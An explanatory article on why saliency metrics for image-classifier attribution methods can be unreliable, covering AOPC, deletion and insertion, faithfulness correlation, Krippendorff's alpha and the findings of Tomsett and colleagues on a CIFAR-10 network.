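# Why saliency metrics can be unreliable: variable scores, implementation choices and inconsistent rankings of attribution methods

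## What do saliency metrics measure, and why are they needed?

An image classifier is a program that takes in the pixels of a picture and returns a score, usually a probability, for each class in a fixed list, such as "dog" or "ship". Almost all image classifiers are now neural networks, which contain thousands or millions of learned numbers, and nobody can tell from these numbers why a given picture was classified as a dog. Attribution methods partly explain the result for a single picture by scoring how important each pixel was to the classifier's output. These scores, arranged in the shape of the picture and coloured, form a saliency map, or heatmap.

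In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) describe a standard classifier that reported a cow in a photograph showing only sheep. The saliency map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, which suggests that the network had seen too few black sheep in training.

A saliency metric is a number meant to measure the quality of such a map or of the method that produced it. Researchers use these numbers to rank attribution methods. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) reported in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* that the numbers can be too unreliable to produce trustworthy rankings.

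### The main attribution methods

A handful of methods recur throughout this literature. In what follows, the "class score" is the network's output for the class under explanation.

- The gradient method takes the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, which is the rate at which the score would change if the pixel changed very slightly.
- Gradient times input multiplies that derivative by the pixel's own value.
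- Integrated Gradients starts from a reference picture $\bar{x}$, often plain black, moves in a straight line to the real picture $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way. Pixel $i$ receives $(x_i-\bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(\bar{x}+\alpha(x-\bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$, where $S$ is the class score.
- SHAP approximates the Shapley value, an idea from game theory: a pixel's average effect on the output over all the orders in which pixels could switch from reference values to real ones.
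- DeepLIFT takes the difference between the output for the picture and the output for a reference picture, and shares it out backwards through the network, layer by layer.
- DeepSHAP is a version of SHAP for deep networks that builds on DeepLIFT.
- Grad-CAM works on the network's last convolutional layer, a coarse grid of detected features. It weights each feature channel by its average gradient, adds the channels up and keeps the positive part.
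- Occlusion covers one region of the picture at a time and records how far the class score falls.
- RISE covers the picture with many random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left the class score high.

Occlusion, RISE and the general form of SHAP need only the classifier's outputs. The others, DeepSHAP included, need access to its insides.

### Why a map needs a score

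These methods often produce different maps for the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use attribution methods at technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. In 86% of the responses to a separate online study with 24 data scientists, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

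Attribution methods can disagree even when none of them is wrong. Suppose a model's output for a two-pixel picture is $3x_1 + x_2$, with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 2$. The gradient method gives the pixels scores of 3 and 1, while gradient times input gives 0 and 2, which reverses their order. Both sets of scores are correct, but they measure slightly different things. The first measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, and the second measures how much each pixel contributed to this particular output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, including the reference picture and what it means for a pixel to be absent. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) likewise concludes that most of the disagreement comes from how methods measure effects, not from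 some explanations being worse than others.

Mathematics alone cannot determine which map is correct either. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that a picture with $d$ pixels has $d$ unknown importance scores and only one prediction from which to determine them. Several methods require the scores to add up to the output, but for a picture of 32 by 32 pixels this gives one equation in 1,024 unknowns, which infinitely many maps satisfy.

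Nobody has the true map for a real network to check a saliency map against. A person's outline of the object is an imperfect substitute, because the classifier may have learned to rely on something else. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a picture of a car on a road. If the network recognised the car partly from the road, a map that highlights the road is right, but a comparison with a box around the car would count it as wrong. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, use a well-known case in which a classifier told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the background. Evidence can also be something missing from the image. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, observe that the absent strokes on the left of a handwritten 3 distinguish it from an 8. Localisation error, the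 share of images on which a box drawn from the map misses the labelled object, is therefore at best an indirect guide to what the model relied on.

A saliency map can also look sensible without being trustworthy. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether each method's maps would change after replacing networks' learned weights with random ones and, separately, after training networks on shuffled labels. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but two other popular methods, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, failed the checks. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data.

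The 2018 checks test attribution methods on a pass-or-fail basis. Passing shows that a map depends on the model, but not how accurately it reflects the model, so the checks cannot rank two methods that both pass. Saliency metrics are meant to provide that ranking, but their scores need testing too. Tomsett and colleagues took inspiration from the 2018 checks to test the metrics, which is why the two papers have nearly identical titles despite covering different things.

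### Fidelity and the removal of pixels

Most of these metrics aim to measure fidelity, which many papers call faithfulness. Fidelity is how well a saliency map agrees with what the model relied on. It doesn't depend on whether people find the map clear or convincing.

Researchers have no true map to compare against, so they use a proxy. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) describes the common approach, which is to remove a feature, measure how far the predicted probability falls, and compare that fall with the importance the map gave the feature. If the map has high fidelity, removing the pixels it marks as important should lower the probability much more than removing the others.

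A classifier takes a full grid of pixels as input, so an evaluator who removes a pixel must put a replacement value in its place. Many papers call this value the "baseline", but other papers use that word for the reference image in Integrated Gradients, which is a separate choice that belongs to the attribution method rather than the metric. Picard and colleagues sort the usual replacement values into four groups: added noise, a single value such as zero or the mean, local substitutes such as the average of the surrounding area, and changes that keep part of the image's frequency content.

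The choice involves a judgement about what counts as missing. Petsiuk and colleagues replaced removed pixels with a constant value, because a network can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings, so blurring would remove too little information. When adding pixels, they started from a blurred image, because a region restored on a plain canvas has a sharp outline that can mislead the classifier. If the outline is oval, for example, the classifier may label the region a balloon.

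### AOPC, deletion, insertion and faithfulness correlation

Removal-based metrics differ in the order of removal, in what they record, and in whether a high or low score is good. The last difference is easy to overlook, and readers who miss it will misread correlations between metrics.

Samek and colleagues introduced the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC. The evaluator ranks the pixels by their saliency scores and removes them one after another, most relevant first (MoRF). Write $f(x^{(k)})$ for the model's output after $k$ removals, with $x^{(0)}$ the intact picture. For one image,

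$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L}\left[f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right]$$

where $L$ is the number of removal steps. This is the average fall in the output along the way. Under MoRF a high AOPC is good, since a good map puts the pixels that matter at the front of the queue. In the original experiments the units were blocks of 9 by 9 pixels, which Samek and colleagues overwrote with random values. They removed 100 blocks, or 15.7% of each picture, and repeated the process ten times to reduce the effect of chance.

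The evaluator can also remove the least relevant pixels first (LeRF). The formula stays the same, but a low AOPC is now good, because if the map is right about which pixels are unimportant, removing them should barely change the output. If MoRF and LeRF scores both track fidelity, they should therefore be negatively correlated. A positive correlation, which can be mistaken for agreement, is a sign that they disagree.

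Deletion and insertion, which Petsiuk and colleagues proposed, are areas under a curve of the model's output. Let $x_{-t}$ be the picture with the top-ranked fraction $t$ of its pixels removed, and let $x_{+t}$ be an empty or blurred picture with only that top fraction restored. Then

$$\text{Deletion}=\int_0^1 f(x_{-t})\,dt,\qquad \text{Insertion}=\int_0^1 f(x_{+t})\,dt.$$

A good result is a low deletion area and a high insertion area, because the output should collapse early under deletion and recover early under insertion. Picard and colleagues call these the most popular fidelity metrics, and they are still in standard use. For example, *Learn to Rank* (2026) presents a new attribution method and reports both metrics with black, mean-coloured and blurred replacement images.

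Deletion is closely related to AOPC under MoRF. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that the average drop in output equals the starting output minus the deletion area, provided that the steps and their weights match, so AOPC rises as the deletion area falls.

Faithfulness correlation, written $F$, does without a queue. In the version that Tomsett and colleagues take from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, the evaluator alters one pixel, records the change in output, restores the pixel and goes on to the next. If $R_i$ is the saliency score of pixel $i$ and $x_i$ is the picture with only that pixel altered, then

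$$F_x=\rho(R,\Delta),\qquad \Delta_i=f(x)-f(x_i),$$

where $\rho$ is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, taken over the pixels of one picture. High is good, and 1 is the maximum. Several recent papers use the same name for a different calculation. As Shanklin and colleagues set it out, the evaluator there replaces random groups of features together and correlates the change in output with the sum of the group's saliency scores. High is good in that version too, as *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), a guide for climate scientists, notes. But a group can reveal effects that no single pixel has alone, so results from the two versions are not interchangeable.

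A further removal-based measure, the concentration score, rewards a small crop that the classifier still recognises.

### A deletion curve with four pixels

Shanklin and colleagues built a toy model with four features, small enough to work through by hand. We can treat the features as pixels and black as the replacement value. The model gives its class a probability of 1.00 when the picture is intact. Blacking out pixel 1 alone lowers this to 0.40, pixel 2 alone to 0.85, pixel 3 alone to 0.90, and pixel 4 alone to 0.95. The probability is 0 when only one pixel, or none, is left.

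Saliency map A gives the four pixels scores of 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, so its removal order is 1, 2, 3, 4. Saliency map B gives them scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05, so its removal order is 2, 3, 1, 4.

Removing pixels in Map A's order takes the probability from 1.00 to 0.40, then 0.30, 0 and 0. Each step covers a quarter of the picture, and the area under a step is its width times the average of its two ends. The four averages are 0.70, 0.35, 0.15 and 0, which add up to 1.20, and a quarter of that is 0.30. Map B's order gives 1.00, 0.85, 0.25, 0 and 0, and an area of 0.40. Low is good, so Map A has the better deletion score. The same toy model supplies the other metrics:

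| Metric | Good when | Map A | Map B | Better map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | low | 0.30 | 0.40 | A |
| AOPC, MoRF | high | 0.66 | 0.58 | A |
| Faithfulness correlation, one pixel at a time | high | 1.00 | −0.10 | A |
| Insertion, from black | high | 0.38 | 0.45 | B |
| AOPC, LeRF | low | 0.60 | 0.54 | B |

Insertion and LeRF rank Map B higher. Removing pixel 1 from the complete image lowers the probability most, but pixels 1 and 2 alone yield a probability of only 0.05, while pixels 2 and 3 alone yield 0.35. The two metrics agree here because, with the same replacement value, restoring the highest-ranked pixels first produces the same series of images as removing the lowest-ranked pixels first, in reverse order.

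### One map or a whole dataset

Each formula above scores one map of one image. Published comparisons normally average these scores over all the test images to get a dataset-level score, which some papers call "global". Samek and colleagues averaged over 5,040 images from each of three datasets. Some metrics, such as those that retrain the classifier on altered images, exist only at the dataset level.

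Someone choosing a default method for a software package may care about its average score across images. Someone deciding whether to believe a particular diagnosis has only one image and one map, and Tomsett and colleagues argue that this second case is often the one that matters. A good average can hide poor maps for individual images. Suppose one method scores 0.9 and 0.1 on two images and another scores 0.4 on both, where higher is better. The first method has the better average, 0.5 against 0.4, but the worse map for the second image.

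### Reliability and validity

A saliency metric can lack reliability or validity, two terms from psychological testing. A reliable metric gives consistent results, and a valid one measures what it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too heavy is reliable but not valid. Likewise, a saliency metric that only counted how many of an image's edges a map traces would consistently rank an edge detector first, but its scores would contain no information about the classifier.

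Tomsett and colleagues point out that a valid metric must be reliable, although a reliable one need not be valid. A scale whose readings vary widely for the same person cannot be measuring that person's weight, and a metric whose results for the same methods shift unpredictably cannot be measuring their fidelity. Researchers can check reliability using only the metric's own scores, whereas checking validity directly would require the true saliency maps, which nobody has.

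## How can a metric be tested when the right answer is unknown?

Researchers can test a metric on artificial images for which the correct saliency map is known. In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues used rules to generate such images, which resembled those in tests of human visual reasoning. This worked only with very simple models, and the results were a poor guide to how metrics behaved with more complex models and datasets.

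They turned instead to psychological testing, which has the same difficulty. Nobody can look up a person's true level of anxiety to check a questionnaire result against it, but psychologists can still check whether results that should agree do.

### Images as raters

Tomsett and colleagues drew an analogy with several psychologists who each give the same set of tests to the same patient. The neural network is the patient, each attribution method is a test, and each image is a psychologist, or "rater". The saliency metric is the rule for scoring the tests. With 10,000 images and five attribution methods, there are 10,000 raters with five scores each.

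Tomsett and colleagues call the analogy imperfect. One important difference is that two psychologists who test the same patient are measuring the same thing, whereas two images yield different maps. If the psychologists' results differ, at least one of them has made an error. But Grad-CAM may really do better than SHAP on a picture of a frog and worse on a picture of a truck, in which case a perfect metric would rank the two methods differently on the two images.

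### Three checks on the same scores

The scores from one metric form a table with a row for each image and a column for each attribution method. The simplest thing to look at is how much the numbers in one column vary. But a large spread may only mean that some images are harder than others, so Tomsett and colleagues proposed three other checks:

- **Agreement between images** (inter-rater reliability) compares the rows. Does the metric put the methods in the same order on every image?
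- **Correlation between methods** (inter-method reliability) compares the columns. When one method's score is high on an image, are the other methods' scores high on it too?
- **Correlation between metrics** (internal consistency reliability) compares a method's column in one metric's table with the same method's column in another's. Do two metrics that both claim to measure fidelity give high scores to the same maps?

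The last two use Spearman's correlation, which is an ordinary correlation computed on ranks. It is 1 when two lists are in the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

These checks are less alike than they sound. In the following invented example, high scores are good under both metrics:

| Image | Metric P, method A | Metric P, method B | Metric Q, method A | Metric Q, method B |
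|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Frog | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ship | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Agreement between images is perfect, because metric P ranks A first on all three and metric Q ranks B first on all three. The correlation between methods is −1 under both metrics, since A's scores fall from dog to ship while B's rise. The correlation between metrics is 1 for each method, even though P and Q disagree about which method is better. This correlation is calculated separately for each method, so it does not show that one metric scores a method higher across all the images than the other metric does.

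Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, likewise warn that agreement between images under one metric does not imply that different metrics give the same ranking. They suggest treating the metrics as the raters instead, which would directly check whether their rankings agree.

A high correlation between methods is also ambiguous. Fresz and colleagues want a high correlation if the metric is meant to help find images or classes that are hard for the classifier, since which images are hard should not depend on the attribution method. But the correlation can be high for reasons unrelated to the maps. AOPC is an average fall in output, so it cannot exceed the output for the intact image. An image that the classifier recognises with a probability of only 0.5 is likely to get a low AOPC whichever method produced the map.

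### Krippendorff's alpha

Agreement between images bears most directly on whether a ranking of attribution methods can be trusted. Tomsett and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that came out of content analysis, where several people classify or rate the same material, such as newspaper articles. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, divides the disagreement found among the raters, $D_o$, by the amount that chance alone would produce, $D_e$, and subtracts the result from 1:

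$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

For rankings, $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the ranks that two images give to the same method. $D_e$ is the average squared difference between any two ranks in the whole table, whichever methods they belong to. (Krippendorff's own rule for ranked data also takes account of how often each rank occurs. In complete rankings without ties, every rank occurs equally often, and plain squared differences give the same alpha.)

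Suppose that four images rank three methods like this:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Image 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Image 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Four images make six pairs. For method A, three of the pairs differ by one rank, so the squared differences add up to 3. For C they also add up to 3, and for B they add up to 8. That makes 14 over 18 comparisons. The whole table holds four 1s, four 2s and four 3s, which form 66 pairs. Of these, 32 differ by one rank and 16 differ by two, so the squared differences add up to 32 + 64 = 96. Therefore

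$$\alpha = 1-\frac{14/18}{96/66}\approx 0.47.$$

This is less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement, although A comes first on three images out of four.

### What a value of alpha means

Alpha is easier to interpret once it is tied to Spearman's correlation. Let there be $m$ images and $k$ methods, with no ties. If two images' ranks for method $i$ differ by $d_i$, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings is

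$$r = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)}.$$

Rearranging this gives an average squared difference of $(k^2-1)(1-r)/6$ per method. Averaging over all pairs of images replaces $r$ with the mean correlation $\bar r$, and the result is $D_o$. For the expected disagreement, the table contains every rank from 1 to $k$ exactly $m$ times, and the average squared difference between two of its entries is

$$D_e=\frac{k^2-1}{6}\cdot\frac{mk}{mk-1}.$$

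Dividing one by the other cancels the factor $(k^2-1)/6$ and leaves

$$\alpha=\bar r+\frac{1-\bar r}{mk}.$$

In the example, the six correlations are 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, with a mean of 0.42. The correction is 0.58/12, or 0.05, which brings the total to 0.47. With thousands of images the correction becomes negligible, and alpha is the average correlation between the rankings from pairs of images. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, give the case of two raters, where alpha for untied ranks is Spearman's correlation. The formula above adds a small correction to this when there are few items.

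Another old statistic, Kendall's $W$, provides a second reading. It takes the average rank of each method over all images, computes the variance of those averages, and divides it by the largest value that this variance could have, which it reaches when every image gives the same ranking. In the example the average ranks are 1.25, 2 and 2.75, and $W$ is 0.56. It is related to the mean correlation by

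$$\bar r=\frac{mW-1}{m-1},$$

so for many images $\bar r$, $W$ and alpha all converge. An alpha of 0.3 on a large test set therefore means that 30% of the variance in ranks goes with the choice of method, and the other 70% is variation from image to image.

Because $W$ cannot be negative, Krippendorff's alpha cannot fall noticeably below zero with complete rankings from thousands of images, although it can fall well below zero in other settings. Tomsett and colleagues read negative values as systematic disagreement, but here even systematic disagreement can give an alpha of about 0. Suppose half the images give the ranking A, B, C and the other half give C, B, A. Two images picked at random are equally likely to have identical or exactly opposite rankings, so alpha is about 0. It would also be about 0 if every image's ranking were random. If the rankings are random, the metric is useless,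 but the even split may mean that there are two kinds of image that need different attribution methods.

### Repeating the measurement

Measuring the same images again would distinguish these situations. Psychologists call this test-retest reliability, and it is the only standard kind of reliability that Tomsett and colleagues left out. They reasoned that their attribution methods and network were deterministic, so a second run would give the same results.

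That is true of the maps, but not of every metric. In their experiments, one of the two ways to replace removed pixels was to give each a random colour, so drawing the colours again gives a somewhat different score. They suggest that this randomness may have lowered alpha for some of the metrics.

The attribution method can also introduce randomness. In *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, Gomez and Mouchère (2023) use Krippendorff's alpha to compare twelve methods, including RISE, for which they draw 8,000 random masks, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over several copies of the image with random noise added. When two such methods are close in quality, their ranking on a given image can depend on which masks or noise were drawn.

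Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, ran what amounts to a test-retest check on Sensitivity-n, a faithfulness correlation that removes pixels in groups. They computed the metric from 100 random sets of pixels each time, which is a tiny sample of the possible sets and a worse one for larger images. They repeated the computation 100 times on each of 256 images and compared the variance within an image, which can only come from the random draws, with the total variance across all measurements. They did the same for a variant that removes random segments of the image instead of scattered pixels. Random draws accounted for a much smaller part of the variance in the segment version, especially on images of 224 by 224 pixels.

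Noise of this kind is the easiest of the problems to fix because averaging over more draws reduces it, but averaging does not remove bias. If a metric always fills removed pixels with the same badly chosen colour, it will produce the same error every time, and if that error favours the same method on every image, alpha will also be high. The way to find out whether such a choice matters is to change it and check whether the ranking changes.

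### How the choice of methods changes alpha

Alpha also depends on which attribution methods are ranked. Suppose we add a method D that comes last on all four images above. The rankings of A, B and C differ exactly as much as before, and the squared differences still add up to 14. But there are now 24 comparisons instead of 18, and the expected disagreement has grown because the ranks run from 1 to 4. Alpha therefore rises from 0.47 to 0.78.

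A method that always ranks last can raise alpha even when the other $k-1$ methods rank in a random order on every image. In that case, alpha approaches $3/(k+1)$ as the number of images grows. Tomsett and colleagues compared four attribution methods and an edge detector, so $k=5$ and alpha could reach 0.5 without any agreement about the order of the four attribution methods. They reported alpha both with and without the edge detector. Including it clearly raised alpha for AOPC when the most relevant pixels were perturbed first, but hardly raised it when the least relevant were perturbed first.

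A method that always came first would have the same effect as one that always came last. Near-duplicate methods have the opposite effect. If A beats B on every image, alpha is 1. Add a near-duplicate of A that ranks just above A on half the images and just below it on the other half, and alpha drops to 0.75, even though both still beat B on every image. Ranks also don't show the size of a gap, so a swap between methods that score 0.500 and 0.501 counts as much as one between methods that score 0.1 and 0.9.

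Hayes and Krippendorff ask that the rated items be independent of one another and randomly sampled from the population under study. A handful of well-known attribution methods, some of them built on others, meet neither condition. An alpha value therefore describes a metric only as applied to a particular list of methods, and two values are comparable only if the lists match.

### How high should alpha be?

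Tomsett and colleagues treat values below 0.65 as a sign of unreliability, though they note that "low" has no strict definition. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, a guide for users of software for coding texts and interviews, repeats Krippendorff's advice to reject data below 0.667 and, in most cases, rely only on data at 0.8 or above. The limit should be stricter when someone's life may depend on the result. Researchers using saliency metrics have often been more lenient. Gevaert and colleagues suggest running a pilot study to choose metrics, and in their own pilot on 64 images they discarded metrics with an alpha below 0.3. Fresz and colleagues considered values from 0.49 to 0.85 consistent enough for choosing between attribution methods.

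A comparison of only two methods, A and B, shows what these limits mean in practice. Suppose A beats B on a share $p$ of a large number of images. Two random images then give the same order with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, for a correlation of 1, and otherwise give opposite orders, for a correlation of −1. The average correlation is $\alpha=(2p-1)^2$.

| Alpha | Share of images on which the better method wins | Where the value comes from |
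|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 77% | Limit in the pilot by Gevaert and colleagues |
| 0.49 | 85% | Lowest value in the range that Fresz and colleagues accepted |
| 0.65 | 90% | Limit that Tomsett and colleagues cite |
| 0.80 | 95% | Usual standard for coded texts, according to ATLAS.ti |

A limit of 0.65 is thus fairly strict. It makes sense for human coders, who follow the same instructions and describe the same articles. Their disagreements are errors, and the data are trustworthy only if one coder could replace another. Images are not interchangeable in this way, because the method with higher fidelity can differ from one image to the next. If A truly has higher fidelity than B on 80% of images, a metric that ranks them correctly on every image will have an alpha of 0.36 and fail the test.

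So a low alpha shows that the ranking of methods on one image is a poor guide to the ranking on the next, but it does not by itself show that the metric is faulty. The strict limits are about right for someone who must choose a method for a single new image. Someone who only wants to know which method is better on average can accept a much lower alpha, because an average over thousands of images can be stable even when the rankings vary from image to image. Hayes and Krippendorff make the same distinction for human raters. They consider Cronbach's alpha appropriate for the reliability of an average and reserve Krippendorff's alpha for agreement between individuals.

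## What did the first test of saliency metrics find?

Tomsett and colleagues ran these checks on one small image classifier and presented the results in 2020 at AAAI, a large AI conference. The team came from IBM, Cardiff University, the US Army Research Laboratory and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton, and the American and British militaries funded the work. In 2024, Fresz and colleagues still knew of little other research that tested the metrics themselves.

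### The experiment

The classifier was a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as dogs and trucks. It had three blocks of two convolutional layers each and a final layer that produced the class probabilities, and it classified 86% of the 10,000 test images correctly. Tomsett and colleagues set all its bias terms (the constants normally added at each layer) to zero because these can cause problems for methods that pass relevance backwards through the layers. They used only one network and a few methods so that they could study the metrics in depth without the distraction of differences between models and datasets.

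They compared four attribution methods:

- The gradient method, which they call sensitivity analysis. Each pixel's score was the largest absolute gradient among its three colour channels.
- Gradient times input. On this network it is equivalent to a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that had come first when Samek and colleagues introduced AOPC.
- DeepSHAP, called SHAP below.
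- Deep Taylor decomposition, which shares the class score out backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. It measures contributions relative to a root point, a nearby input at which the contribution would vanish.

The gradient method and deep Taylor decomposition give only positive or zero scores, while gradient times input and SHAP also give negative scores to pixels that count against the class.

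Tomsett and colleagues made a fifth set of maps with a Sobel edge detector, which marks places where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. These maps were a control that real attribution methods should beat. As another control, they removed each image's pixels in 100 random orders.

The metrics were AOPC under MoRF, AOPC under LeRF, and faithfulness correlation ($F$). For AOPC, they removed up to 100 single pixels, about a tenth of the image. One pixel covers 0.1% of a CIFAR-10 image, close to the 0.16% covered by a 9 by 9 pixel block in the larger images Samek and colleagues used. For $F$, they picked 100 pixel positions at random and altered the same positions in every image. They ran everything twice, once replacing removed pixels with the dataset mean and once with random colours.

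$F$ came from a setting that suited it better. In *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola applied it to tabular data and to networks designed so that a feature could be switched off exactly. They warned that removing a feature is not always meaningful in an ordinary image network.

### Averages and single images

The confidence intervals around the average AOPC scores were so narrow that they barely show in the published graphs, but individual scores varied widely from image to image under every metric. Earlier papers, including the one by Samek and colleagues, had reported only averages, which hid this variation.

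An average can have a narrow confidence interval even when the individual scores vary widely. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so with 10,000 images it is one hundredth of the standard deviation. Suppose two methods average 0.30 and 0.32, and both have scores with a standard deviation of 0.2. If their scores vary independently, the gap between the averages is seven times its standard error, which leaves no real doubt about which average is higher. But if the scores also follow a bell curve, the method with the higher average gets the higher score on only 53% of images.

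The average $F$ was close to zero for every method, and the edge detector had the lowest average with both replacement values. Even the best method's scores were therefore only weakly related to the effect of changing a single pixel. Some of the spread in $F$ must come from the small sample of pixels. A correlation calculated from 100 pixels has a standard error of about 0.1 when the true value is near zero, so one image's $F$ could easily be off by 0.1 or 0.2 because of which pixels were sampled. Using all 1,024 pixels would remove this error, but Tomsett and colleagues thought it would take too much computation.

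### A different colour, a different winner

Changing what replaced the removed pixels changed the ranking of methods under both MoRF and $F$. Under MoRF, where a high AOPC is good, gradient times input came first with the dataset mean, while SHAP came first with random colours. The gradient method and deep Taylor decomposition were indistinguishable with the mean, but the gradient method was ahead with random colours.

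Both runs used the same network, images and saliency maps, so the replacement colour caused the change, and more test images would not have removed it. Picard and colleagues later found that rankings by deletion and insertion are also highly sensitive to this choice. The LeRF ranking, however, was the same with both replacement values.

But under LeRF, where a low AOPC is good, the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition scored best, SHAP came third, and gradient times input came last. Tomsett and colleagues call this the opposite of the MoRF ranking. The reversal is not exact, but gradient times input fell from first place under MoRF (with mean replacement) to last, and the edge detector rose from a low rank to a high one.

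The edge detector's high ranking is more worrying than a disagreement about two real attribution methods, because its maps do not depend on the network. They may be partly right by chance, because classifiers use outlines. But a metric that ranks them above most maps computed from the network is a poor measure of fidelity.

### Why did MoRF and LeRF disagree?

Tomsett and colleagues attribute the reversal partly to edges. An edge detector gives its lowest scores to large areas of even colour, such as a clear sky. LeRF replaces these areas with the dataset mean first, which removes little information that distinguishes a ship from a truck. MoRF replaces the edge pixels first, but giving them all the same average colour leaves the outline visible at a different contrast. The classifier can still use the outline, so its output falls less than it would if the outline were gone. The same applies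 to deep Taylor decomposition, whose maps resemble edge maps.

If this explanation is right, random colours should improve the MoRF scores of both methods by breaking up outlines, and they did. However, random colours also disrupt areas of even colour, and the LeRF ranking stayed the same. Surviving edges therefore explain the poor MoRF scores better than they explain the good LeRF scores.

*A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) gives a different explanation, which does not depend on the replacement colour. A compact map, whose high scores lie together, does better under MoRF than a map whose high scores are scattered over the picture. Removing the compact map's top pixels can remove a whole part of the picture, such as a ship's outline, while removing the scattered map's top pixels leaves some of every part. The scattered map does better under LeRF, because removing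 its low-scoring pixels also leaves some of every part, whereas the compact map's low-scoring pixels may include the whole sky. If this explanation is right, MoRF and LeRF scores depend on how a map's high scores are arranged as well as on its fidelity.

Neither explanation accounts for the worst LeRF results. Gradient times input and SHAP did well under MoRF but worse than random removal under LeRF. Tomsett and colleagues suspected that the methods' negative scores were the cause. LeRF removed the pixels with the most negative scores first, rather than those with scores closest to zero. If a pixel counts against the class, removing it should raise the output and improve the LeRF score. But the network had already given 59% of the test images a probability of at least 0.99, so the output for those images had almost no room to rise.

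The network computes a raw score for each class and then converts these scores into probabilities. If the winning class is 6 units ahead of the others combined, its probability is 0.9975. Removing a pixel that had lowered the lead by 1 raises the probability only to 0.9991, whereas it would have raised a probability of 0.50 to 0.73. But if the removal damages the picture and reduces the lead by 3, the probability falls from 0.9975 to 0.95. When the network is confident, removing a pixel with a correct negative saliency score therefore barely raises the probability, while removing one with a wrong negative score can lower it much more.

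To test this explanation, Tomsett and colleagues separately examined the 1,600 images that the network gave a probability of 0.8 or less. On these images, gradient times input and SHAP did better than random removal under LeRF. This is good evidence that confident predictions are part of the problem, although images with less confident predictions may differ from the rest in other ways. In their later, larger comparison, Gevaert and colleagues used raw scores, which have no ceiling, instead of probabilities.

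Scores also depended on the class. Maps of frogs generally had better MoRF and $F$ scores than maps of other classes but worse LeRF scores. The MoRF and LeRF results could arise if the network's output falls easily on pictures of frogs whichever pixels are changed first, since a large fall is good under MoRF and bad under LeRF. Tomsett and colleagues left the causes to future work, but expected them to involve the features that distinguish each class, how the network represents those features, and how well the maps capture them. The test set contained 1,000 images of each class, and a different mixture would have produced different averages.

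### Agreement between images

The rankings on individual images were even less consistent than the dataset-level rankings. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for each version of the metrics.

| Metric | Pixels removed | Mean, with edge detector | Random colours, with edge detector | Mean, without edge detector | Random colours, without edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ | one at a time | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
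| MoRF | 20 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| MoRF | 40 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| MoRF | 60 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| MoRF | 80 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| MoRF | 100 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF | 20 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| LeRF | 40 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LeRF | 60 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| LeRF | 80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| LeRF | 100 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

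The 99.9% confidence intervals extend at most 0.03 to either side of these values, so every interval lies above zero. The methods' rankings agreed across images more than chance would produce, but not by much. The highest value, 0.48, is well below the limit of 0.65, and it falls to 0.37 without the edge detector, which ranked low under MoRF fairly consistently. If only two methods were compared, an alpha of 0.37 would mean that the better one ranked higher on 80% of images, and an alpha of 0.04, the lowest in the table, would mean that it did so on 60%.

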